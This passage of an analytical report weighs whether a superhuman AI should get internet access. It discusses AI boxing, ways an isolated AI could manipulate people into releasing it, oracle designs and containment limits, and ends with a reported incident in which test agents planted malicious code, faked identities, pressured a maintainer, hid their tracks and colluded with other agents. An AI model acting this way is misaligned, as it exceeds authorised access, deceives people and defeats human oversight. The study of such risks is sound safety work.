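Kelly's objection is usually an argument against high hopes for AI, but if it is right, isolating an AI also sacrifices more of the good it could do. Suppose that an isolated AI can direct only half as much physical work as a connected one. In the example above, its ceiling falls from 2 to 1, and no amount of extra intelligence makes up the difference. If Kelly is wrong and thought is enough, an isolated AI could deliver most of its cures as text, so people who expect a superhuman AI to cure cancer through intelligence alone have little reason to connect it.

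How much an isolated AI loses in practice depends on whether people are willing to run its experiments. If they run nearly all of them, *P* hardly falls. Amodei adds that some limits would ease over time, because an AI could invent faster experiments or reduce the need for animal studies. The model's ceiling depends on physical work staying fixed, so Kelly may be right about the first year and Amodei about the tenth.

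Another doubt is whether a superhuman AI could solve problems that are not mainly scientific. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (a chapter for Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann's *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, 2026, circulated as a draft before peer review) argues that problems like climate change persist partly because many parties who follow their short-term interests would have to act differently. A solution would have to work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone, and there may be no such solution. The chapter concludes that the hope of one doesn't justify taking large risks to build superintelligence.

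If that is right, faster experiments would do little for these problems. An AI could help by persuading the parties to cooperate, which would be easier if it could reach them directly. But connecting a superhuman AI so that it can change the minds of governments and voters is about the most dangerous use of the internet there is.

### The dilemma of isolation

Preventing an AI from harming anyone is easy if it doesn't have to be useful. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete, and call such an AI "safe but useless". The philosopher David Chalmers similarly argued in 2010 that nobody can learn anything from a system if no information gets out of it.

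So the developer has to open some channel, and the AI can use that channel for harm as well. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. For it to give the world technology that no human could have invented, Alice has to build things she doesn't fully understand. They write that the AI has in effect acquired arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" Because her job is to do what the AI suggests, it doesn't have to hypnotise her or trick her into connecting it to the internet.

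An isolated AI might also try to persuade someone to release it. Yudkowsky once played the part of such an AI in a private chat, bet the other player that he could persuade them to release him, and won. This is weak evidence either way. The other player stood to lose only twenty dollars and may have given in more easily than someone guarding a real AI would, but a superhuman AI might also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

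*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists other methods, such as pretending to be benevolent, bribery and blackmail. It also describes a subtler one from earlier work by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. An oracle could give answers that look harmless but change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release.

Safety comes in degrees, so Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in concluding that whoever lets an AI affect the world in order to use it loses the safety of isolation. Alice can take time over a suggestion, show it to a colleague, or refuse it. She can also test an invention she doesn't understand, just as doctors rely on trials when they don't fully understand how a drug works. A trial can't detect a harm that nobody thought to look for, so it would be a poor defence against an AI that planned the harm. It is still better than no defence, and an AI with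 its own laboratory account could avoid trials altogether.

Yudkowsky and Soares also write that AI companies are making every effort to connect their systems, because an AI that can read a customer's email earns more money. They add that a company that held back would lose to a more reckless one. OpenAI has decided to train its frontier models offline, but this is only a partial exception because it still sells agents that browse the web.

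### Oracles with safer channels

Several researchers have looked for a channel narrow enough to be safe but still useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two designs. Both assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and knows at least one answer that would eventually get it released.

Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. Suppose the doctor asks how many of 100 patients a drug will help. Before anyone sees the answer, a machine makes a random choice. Most of the time, it switches the oracle off with a reward of zero and then shows the doctor the answer. Occasionally, perhaps once in a hundred questions, it hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real result, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In symbols, the reward is:

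R = I_E × S(F, o)

*E* is the event that the machine hides the answer, and I_E is 1 if this happens and 0 otherwise. *F* is the true number of patients helped, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a score that is highest, on average, for an honest estimate, such as −(F − o)². If the oracle thinks that 40 and 60 patients are equally likely, it loses 100 points on average by answering 50, and 200 by answering 60.

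The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer. If people read the answer, the oracle has already been switched off with a reward of zero, which nothing they do next can change. If nobody reads it, it can't influence anyone. The oracle therefore does best by accurately predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and that prediction is also useful to the doctor who reads it.

The design still requires someone to give the drug to 100 patients whenever the machine hides its answer, because otherwise there is no result to compare the answer with. It also rules out asking a second oracle the same question afterwards, since the first might anticipate this and adjust its answer. The predictions can also be wrong if publishing them changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits partly depended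 on the published forecasts. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts, but not when the public saw them. Medical outcomes are less sensitive to publicity than share prices, though a confident forecast could affect which patients volunteer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that people already consider safe. In the extreme case, it says yes or no. They discuss a limit of five bits, which is enough to pick one of 32 answers. Even an answer this short could save years of trials if the doctor has 32 existing drugs to choose from and one of them works.

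Describing a new invention takes too much information for such a narrow channel. Each position in a protein holds one of 20 building blocks, so describing an arbitrary protein of 100 positions takes about 432 bits, or 87 answers of five bits each. Spreading a message over many answers is dangerous again, because answers that are safe one at a time can combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into small parts and check one by one, but nobody can easily check a fifth of a protein. This kind of oracle is much better at choosing among human ideas than at supplying its own, but Amodei's forecast depends mainly on new ideas.

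Both designs also assume that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question. If training gave it some other goal, such as calculating as many decimals of pi as possible, it would accept a reward of zero for an answer that led somebody to build more computers. To know that an oracle has the right goal, the developer would have to solve part of the problem that made isolation attractive.

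### Machine-checked proofs and Scientist AI

Mathematics requires much less trust in the AI. An AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a small, simple program can check every step. If people state the theorem themselves and read only the program's result, the AI has almost no opportunity to manipulate them. As long as the checker works, they can trust the result even if the AI is dishonest. The same method can show that software meets an exact specification, so an isolated AI could write safer programs for banks or hospitals.

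But people have to write the specification, and a program can meet it and still do harm that they forgot to exclude. Medicine benefits less, because nobody can define a safe drug in terms that a proof checker could use. An isolated AI could prove that a molecule fits a mathematical model of a protein, but doctors would still need a trial.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would rather remove the AI's motive for escaping. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having goals in it. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Asked whether a drug will work, it might put the chance at 70%, but it would have no goal that depended on whether anyone took the drug. Bengio also wants to use such a system as a guard that estimates how likely another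 AI's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. If this worked, it would make an AI safer whether it was connected or isolated.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* gives a reason to doubt that an isolated AI could do all the same good. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it argues that an AI able to solve problems we can't would need the freedom to set its own goals and look for information. A system without that freedom might be safe but not clever enough. This is a claim about minds in general, and AlphaFold is at least a small counterexample, since it solved a hard problem without choosing any goals.

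A more practical worry is that users can turn a question-answering system into an agent. They need only a short program that queries the system for the action that would best achieve some aim, carries out that action, reports the result, and repeats the process. Bengio's design might keep the AI from having a goal of escaping, but the developer would still have to control who could connect it to other systems, and to which ones.

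### What the impossibility theorem proves

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that perfect containment is impossible even in principle. They base this on a theorem with a short proof. The theorem reached a wider public in 2021, when a journal published the paper alongside a press release.

Alfonseca and colleagues begin with a program, Harm(R, D), that checks other programs for harm. It takes any program *R* and any input *D*, and returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and "false" if it wouldn't. For a superintelligence, *D* could be as complex as the state of the world. Harm must always finish and never be wrong. A second program, Control, would block *R* whenever Harm returns "true" and let it run otherwise. They call a superintelligence containable if such a control strategy exists for it.

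The proof also uses a result from the 1930s about what is called the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The program would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the tester would be wrong either way.

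Alfonseca and colleagues then construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program *T* and input *I*, and does two things in order:

1. It runs *T* on *I*, in isolation, so that this step harms nobody.
2. It carries out an instruction that harms humans.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if *T* stops. It therefore harms humans if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.

If Harm existed, we could use it to check HaltHarm. A result of "true" would mean that *T* stops, and "false" would mean that it runs forever. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm can't exist.

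For example, suppose *T* searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have looked for such a number since the eighteenth century without finding one or proving that there is none. To decide whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous, Harm would have to determine whether such a number exists. To work for every version, it would also have to answer every other question of this kind that anybody could write into *T*.

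The proof is correct, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is harmless. The "busy beaver" problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, illustrates this. It asks how much a very small program can write before it stops. No general method can answer it, and they reported that nobody had managed to prove that about 40 programs with five states run forever. But in 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals settled all the remaining five-state cases and had a computer check the proof.

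Developers also don't need a checker that is always right. They could use one that lets a program run only if it can verify that the program is harmless. Such a checker would refuse the version of HaltHarm that searches for the even number, because it couldn't determine whether the program was dangerous. It would sometimes refuse harmless programs but would never allow a harmful one, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a checker. The simplest example refuses every program, like the concrete around Yudkowsky and Soares's computers. The proof doesn't settle the practical question of whether a better one could approve enough useful work.

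Alfonseca and colleagues think an isolated AI couldn't do the same good. They note that engineers can formally verify only very restricted kinds of programs, for example in train scheduling, and that a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the world. They may well be right about the AI itself. However, a developer can instead check each proof or piece of software the AI produces, and keep the unverified AI isolated. A developer can also set time limits. If HaltHarm must shut down after an hour, a checker can simulate that hour to find out whether it reaches the harmful step.

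The proof doesn't depend on intelligence or harm. If we replace the harmful instruction with one that prints "hello", the same steps show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will print "hello". Alfonseca and colleagues admit that we already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and that our phones have not yet started a nuclear war. They doubt that we can count on the same practical safety with a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, since nobody has experience with a superintelligence, but it isn't part of the theorem.

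The theorem gives no reason to prefer isolation either, because no general checker could identify which of an isolated AI's answers are harmful. Doctors prescribe drugs without proof that they will harm nobody, because they can estimate how often a drug helps and harms. A developer deciding whether to connect a superhuman AI needs similar estimates, which computability theory doesn't provide.

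## Models that weigh the benefit against the risk of catastrophe

Even a developer with good estimates of the benefits and risks would need a rule for comparing them. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models for weighing the two when deciding whether, when or how fast to develop or use AI as a whole. None of the models treats internet access as a separate choice, so the examples below apply them to a question they were not built for.

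### A break-even rule

The simplest rule compares two versions of the same superhuman AI, one without the live internet and one with it. Let V be the value of the future without any gains from the AI. Let b0 be the gains from the AI without the live internet and b1 the gains with it, and let p0 and p1 be the chances of an existential catastrophe in the two cases. If a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, connecting the AI is better only if:

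(1 − p1)(V + b1) > (1 − p0)(V + b0)

In an invented example, V is 100, the AI adds 20 without the live internet and 30 with it, and the risk without it is 1%. The right-hand side is 0.99 × 120, or 118.8, and the left-hand side is larger only while p1 is below about 8.6%. The developer could therefore accept more than seven extra percentage points of risk for ten extra units of benefit.

If an offline copy of the web already yields 28 of the 30 units, the limit on p1 falls to about 2.5%. The connected AI is as useful as before, but the developer gives up only 2 units by refusing to connect it.

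The limit also falls if the future is worth more. If V is 10,000, because future generations count, and b0 is 20 again, connecting pays only while p1 is below about 1.1%. That is barely above the risk without a connection. Rearranging the rule makes the reason clearer:

p1 − p0 < (1 − p0)(b1 − b0) / (V + b1)

The added risk worth taking depends on the extra gain over the next-best option, divided by everything a catastrophe would destroy.

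Raising V alone assumes that future generations gain nothing extra from the connection. If b0 and b1 also grow a hundredfold, the limit returns to 8.6%. Which assumption is right depends on whether the connection changes what humanity eventually achieves or only how soon it achieves it. If an isolated AI would find the same cures ten years later, people born in 2200 would gain almost nothing from connecting it, but a catastrophe would prevent them from being born.

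Connecting the AI can be better than isolating it but worse than having no superhuman AI. If V is again 100, an isolated AI might add 20 with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a connected one 30 with a 25% risk. The connected AI is then worth 97.5 on average and the isolated one 96, but having no superhuman AI is worth 100.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People choose how long to use it.

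They have to weigh consumption against life. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. He calls this ratio v(c), because it changes with consumption *c*. Using the AI for one more year pays as long as:

δ × v(c) < g

Here *g* is the growth the AI brings and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, people should keep using the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

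How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, they should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three.

If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, an average American has 6 units today and could never have more than 7, however much they consumed. People should then stop using the AI after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% total risk of catastrophe.

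The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, people shouldn't use the AI at all, for any of these values of γ. Jones admits that both risk rates are "completely made up".

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk taken at the start. If γ is 2 and AI raises growth from 2% a year to 10%, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Immediate infinite consumption would raise that limit to only 7.1%. It would lift well-being from 6 units to the ceiling of 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if the alternative were stagnation. But ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the ceiling, which halves the risk worth taking. As in the break-even rule, the acceptable risk depends on the next-best option.

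Longer lives change the result much more than wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29.0% if γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ is 3. Longer lives have this larger effect because extra wealth adds little for people who are already rich, while a second century of life can be as good as the first. Jones says deaths from disease and deaths from an AI catastrophe are "in the same units".

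Giving more weight to the future does not always call for more caution. It pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but if AI also brings longer lives, future people gain from them too, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%. In a simpler example of his, the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so someone who wants to maximise total well-being would accept a 50% chance of extinction in return.

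For internet access, the acceptable risk depends on whether the longer lives require the connection. If only a connected AI can halve the death rate, Jones's 29% applies. But suppose an isolated AI can do that too, and the connection only raises growth from 2% to 10%. His formula, with γ at 2, then gives a limit of about 4.3% on the added risk. Jones didn't make this calculation, and his inputs are no more certain here than in his own examples. The calculation suggests that his most permissive results have little bearing on internet access unless isolation would lead to more deaths.

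Jones treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's own chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, and Jones acknowledges that this view would lower the limits. He also leaves out safety research, which might make it better to wait, but Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes it. Houlden's original table of the best pauses contained a coding error, and in August 2025 he reported that, with the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

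### The deaths that delay allows

Bostrom supplied much of the argument for caution, but he also made a prominent argument for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, so he compares launching one to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it.

He counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. On average, these people have about 40 years left. If new medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching a superintelligence at once, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, is then better for them than never launching one if:

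(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If the new medicine adds only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

The 97% figure assumes that the alternative is never launching, but a developer can also launch later. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom treats 40 remaining years of life as a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it every year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points. But one person in 40 dies during that year, and 80% of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses 2% of people. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best wait is about eight months. At a starting risk of 50%, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by five points and loses little more than 1% of people, so the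 best wait is more than nine years.

These are the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* if people value distant years as much as near ones:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
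| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Launching at once is the best choice in that row, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly that most people would die of something else first. But the result is sensitive to the discount rate. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait in the same case becomes 29 years.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of short delays. It uses a 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. People with an average of 40 years left mostly face little danger this year, and their risk rises as they age. At 0.8%, the loss from the first year of waiting in the example is about 0.6 percentage points instead of two, so waiting longer than eight months looks worthwhile.

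The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the highest acceptable risk of connecting an AI that already exists. Suppose an isolated superhuman AI would find the same cures one year later than a connected one. Connecting it would then save about 0.8% of the people alive today, so a 0.8% increase in the risk of catastrophe would cancel the gain, even ignoring future generations. If connecting it saves only a month, the limit is about 0.06%. Both limits are on the high side, because they assume that the cures end nearly all deaths as soon as the AI finds them. The 97% limit would apply only if an isolated AI could never find the cures.

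Part of Bostrom's paper supports a period of isolation. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test it under controlled conditions and use its help. In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, then 5%. The best pause before full deployment is then 1.3 years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A superhuman AI without internet access is roughly at the stage where he thinks a pause is most useful.

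The pause should be longer if the death rate falls. In the same scenario, but with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if the death rate first drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom imagines this drop coming from a medical breakthrough that doesn't require the full launch of a superintelligence. An isolated superhuman AI might provide one, and the better its medicine, the less reason there would be to rush to connect it to the internet.

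Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was appalled by Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work had treated as enormously important. He calls the paper's explicit restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the policy his calculations support. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue the restriction is correct. He considers it one component of a more plausible view and wanted to study that component separately.

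A commenter in that discussion argued that, by the same reasoning, if only the living count, earlier generations should have gambled everything on even a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments also spend far more on current citizens than on people in the distant future. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that caring less about future people is different from being indifferent to extinction. The commenter's objection seems right to me, but only as a criticism of using Bostrom's numbers alone.

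 He says himself that they don't support any particular policy without the considerations he set aside.

Häggström also doubts that living people want what the model assumes. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but the model does rely on extra centuries being worth a great deal. Bostrom tested a version in which each further year of life is worth less than the one before. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting about a year, a much smaller difference than Häggström expects. Both versions also assume that life after the launch is twice as good and discount the future by 3%.

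He worries most that powerful people will treat the paper as advice. Soon after it appeared, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized it in his newsletter under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

### Staged access and the value of waiting

A developer can keep the AI offline for now and decide later whether to connect it. Waiting can be worthwhile if harm would be irreversible and evidence is still arriving. Economists call the benefit of keeping both choices open "option value".

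The invented numbers from the break-even rule illustrate this. V is 100, the gains are 20 without the live internet and 30 with it, and isolation carries a 1% risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that connecting the AI adds no risk, and a 10% chance that the AI is dangerous and connecting it would certainly cause a catastrophe. Connecting it at once is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 130, or about 115.8. Isolation is worth 118.8, so it seems better not to connect the AI.

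But the developer could first let the AI read live pages under close supervision. If this trial exposes eight out of ten dangerous AIs, the developer can isolate those and connect the rest. The average value then rises to about 125.3, higher than for either connecting at once or permanent isolation. The trial is better than permanent isolation as long as it exposes more than a quarter of dangerous AIs. These figures assume that the trial does no harm and never flags a safe AI as dangerous.

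*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a similar problem for a whole economy. Every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster, but nobody knows at first whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched can't go back.

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever happen. In the model's main example, people start by putting that chance at 20%, and a disaster, if it is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, their estimate falls to about 8%. A sector should switch to the new technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. If half the sectors that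 have switched can't go back, full adoption takes about 40 years.

Surprisingly, they find that if the possible damage is large, a technology that grows faster should eventually spread more slowly. Raising its growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year lengthens the 40 years to almost 60. This is because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, and because a short delay loses little of the total benefit when future growth is fast. If the possible damage is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

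Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets sectors with little potential for harm use the technology freely and makes the others wait. (This is unrelated to the sandboxes that confine an AI's code.) Internet access could be phased in similarly, with permissions taking the place of sectors. The doctor's AI might read live trial listings this year and submit forms next year, but get an open network connection only much later, if at all.

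The analogy is weakest in the cases where a superhuman AI would be most dangerous. In the model, trouble in one sector doesn't spread to the others, but an AI that is reading web pages might find a flaw in a server and use it to give itself every other permission. Granting access in stages is useful only if people can still reverse the first stage. Years without trouble are reassuring only if a dangerous AI would have caused some by then. An AI that behaves well until it has enough access would pass the trial. If most dangerous AIs did this, the trial in the example would expose fewer than a quarter of them, which would make it worse than permanent isolation.

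Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors use the technology. That assumption would fit a developer who can learn enough from an isolated AI. But if some dangers appear only online, a small amount of access might be the only way to learn about them. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this kind of experiment to future work.

Evidence can also justify launching sooner. Bostrom modelled a developer who starts out not knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and who runs imperfect tests as safety research advances. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are still better off on average. The developer has to be willing to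 act on the results, whether they favour launching sooner or later.

Waiting to connect the AI would lead to more deaths if the connection would bring a treatment to patients sooner, but only a few more if an isolated AI and its staff could do the same work almost as fast. The harm from waiting could be large in the first weeks of an epidemic, when hospitals need answers the same day. It would also be large if other dangers, such as engineered diseases, were growing and only a connected AI could counter them.

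These deaths count against staged access when it is compared with connecting the AI at once, but not when it is compared with permanent isolation, which would also leave patients without help from the live internet. In the invented example, staged access is worth 9.5 units more than connecting at once, and the whole benefit of the connection is only ten units. The delay would have to destroy nearly all of that benefit before connecting at once was better. If the chance that the AI is dangerous were much smaller, even a short delay could do more harm than it prevents.

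### What the models leave out

The models add up gains and losses across people, but the people who gain may not be the ones who bear the risk. A developer earns money from a connected AI, and its customers get treatments first, while a catastrophe would affect everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman model one version of this problem, in which companies adopt the technology too quickly because they pay for only part of the damage they cause. No company could pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards. A tax equal to the expected damage to others would correct the companies' incentives, but a government would have to know how large that damage is.

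Some people also have more reason than others to accept the risk. Jones notes that people who consume little have more to gain from growth, so they would rationally accept more risk than the rich. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they may not live to see a later one. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. But the rich may get the new medicine first, and the poor would then take the same risk for a smaller or later benefit.

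An average also can't show whether anyone agreed to the risk. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of living in a world where a superhuman AI is connected to the internet. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In reply to a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that a calculation can inform a decision no matter who makes it. That is true, but a developer who relies on the calculation still makes the decision for everyone else.

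A rival developer's recklessness is not in itself a reason to connect a second AI. Suppose the rival's AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe whatever this developer does. That multiplies both sides of the break-even rule by 0.95, which cancels out. If the rival's connected AI also produces the cures, the second connection adds even less. The case for connecting improves only if doing so would make the rival less dangerous, for example because the second AI could better defend other people's computers if it were online.

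Developers may not reason this way. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. It concludes that sharing safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because it could make the gamble attractive to someone who would otherwise have waited. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that any such lead is only a few months.

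Nobody has measured p1, and this is the largest gap. Acemoglu and Lensman based their 20% on a survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10%, then doubled it to include lesser disasters. Even a perfect estimate of that kind would cover the risk from AI as a whole rather than the risk that a connection adds. If V is 10,000, the developer has to know whether connecting the AI adds more or less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. To show with 95% confidence that an ordinary machine fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can test a connection this way, because the first failure might end humanity.

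## Controlled tests of AI systems with and without the internet

Researchers can test today's weaker systems much more safely than a superhuman AI. Ideally, they would give one model the same tasks with and without an internet connection and change nothing else. The experiments below are less controlled. Some compare different models or add several tools at once, and the best-known tests of behaviour had a live connection either in every run or in none.

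### How much the web helps an AI answer questions

Developers often publish a new model's scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. But the tools usually include a code environment as well as web search. Suppose a model scores 40% without tools and 50% with them. Some of the extra ten points may come from looking up facts, and the rest from having a computer do the arithmetic, which an AI could also do without internet access. A web search might also find an exam question together with its answer, because people discuss popular tests online. That would raise the score without making the model better at questions nobody has answered yet.

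Researchers can reduce this last problem by storing the pages in advance. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) describes one such test, BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 complex research questions and a fixed collection of documents. The collection contains supporting documents that people have checked, along with others that look relevant but don't help. Comparisons between agents are fair because they all search the same pages. However, the test's builders made sure that the collection contained the supporting documents, so the test can't measure what an offline copy might leave out, such as a trial that opened last week and that the doctor's AI needs to find.

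A small comparison in *Revisiting Task-Oriented Dataset Search in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the problem. Two systems had to find a dataset suited to a given piece of research. KATS searched a collection of papers that its users had chosen beforehand, while Google's Gemini Deep Research browsed the live web. In one case, Google's agent made two attempts and visited about 100 websites. It suggested six datasets the first time and eight the second, and the known answer was among them. The experimenters had hidden the paper containing that answer from KATS, but it was still on the web. They acknowledge that this favoured Google's agent.

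An offline copy would fail in the same way whenever it lacked the crucial page. But the two systems differed in much more than internet access, and a couple of cases can't show how often live browsing does better. An offline collection can also hold documents that the public web doesn't, such as a hospital's own records.

The evidence conflicts on whether live internet access matters for training. OpenAI has said that its models don't need it. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared small research agents with about 7 billion parameters each (the numbers adjusted during training). Agents trained on a static or simulated web consistently did worse than agents trained on the live one. But different teams had built the agents using different methods, so live access may not explain the whole difference.

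*OffSeeker* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. Its developers trained a similarly small agent entirely offline, on examples prepared in advance, and it got strong results on six research benchmarks. They also avoided paying for searches during training and found the process more stable. The result suggests that a model needn't be online while it learns, but it doesn't show that a developer could do without the live web altogether, because the examples may have drawn on it. OpenAI knows better than anyone outside it whether the result holds for models as large as its own.

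Finding information is also only part of practical science. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group. With groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people compared with five, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

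People with access to the whole public web failed more than nine times out of ten, which matters more here than the difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues note that written tests miss hands-on skill and knowledge that people acquire only by practice. This fits Kelly's view that reading can't replace experiments. But the models date from mid-2025 and the participants were novices, so the trial can't show how much a 2026 model would help an experienced biologist. It also compared people with and without an AI, rather than an AI with and without the internet. On internet access, it mainly suggests that looking things up helps laboratory work less than one might hope, and that an AI would gain more from a connection that let it order experiments from skilled people.

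### Agents with a live connection

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned a lot about agents on the live internet from tests that weren't designed to study internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents using seven models attempted a hacking exercise inside simulated computer networks. The cyber classifiers were off, and AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

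In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. It researched the people who maintain the project, invented several identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in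 several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol, too, used a login token that another company's agent had left in public. The runs were therefore not independent, and 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do such things by itself. AISI had kept the agents in separate sandboxes, but the internet connection let them reach each other through a public website, which nobody seems to have planned for.

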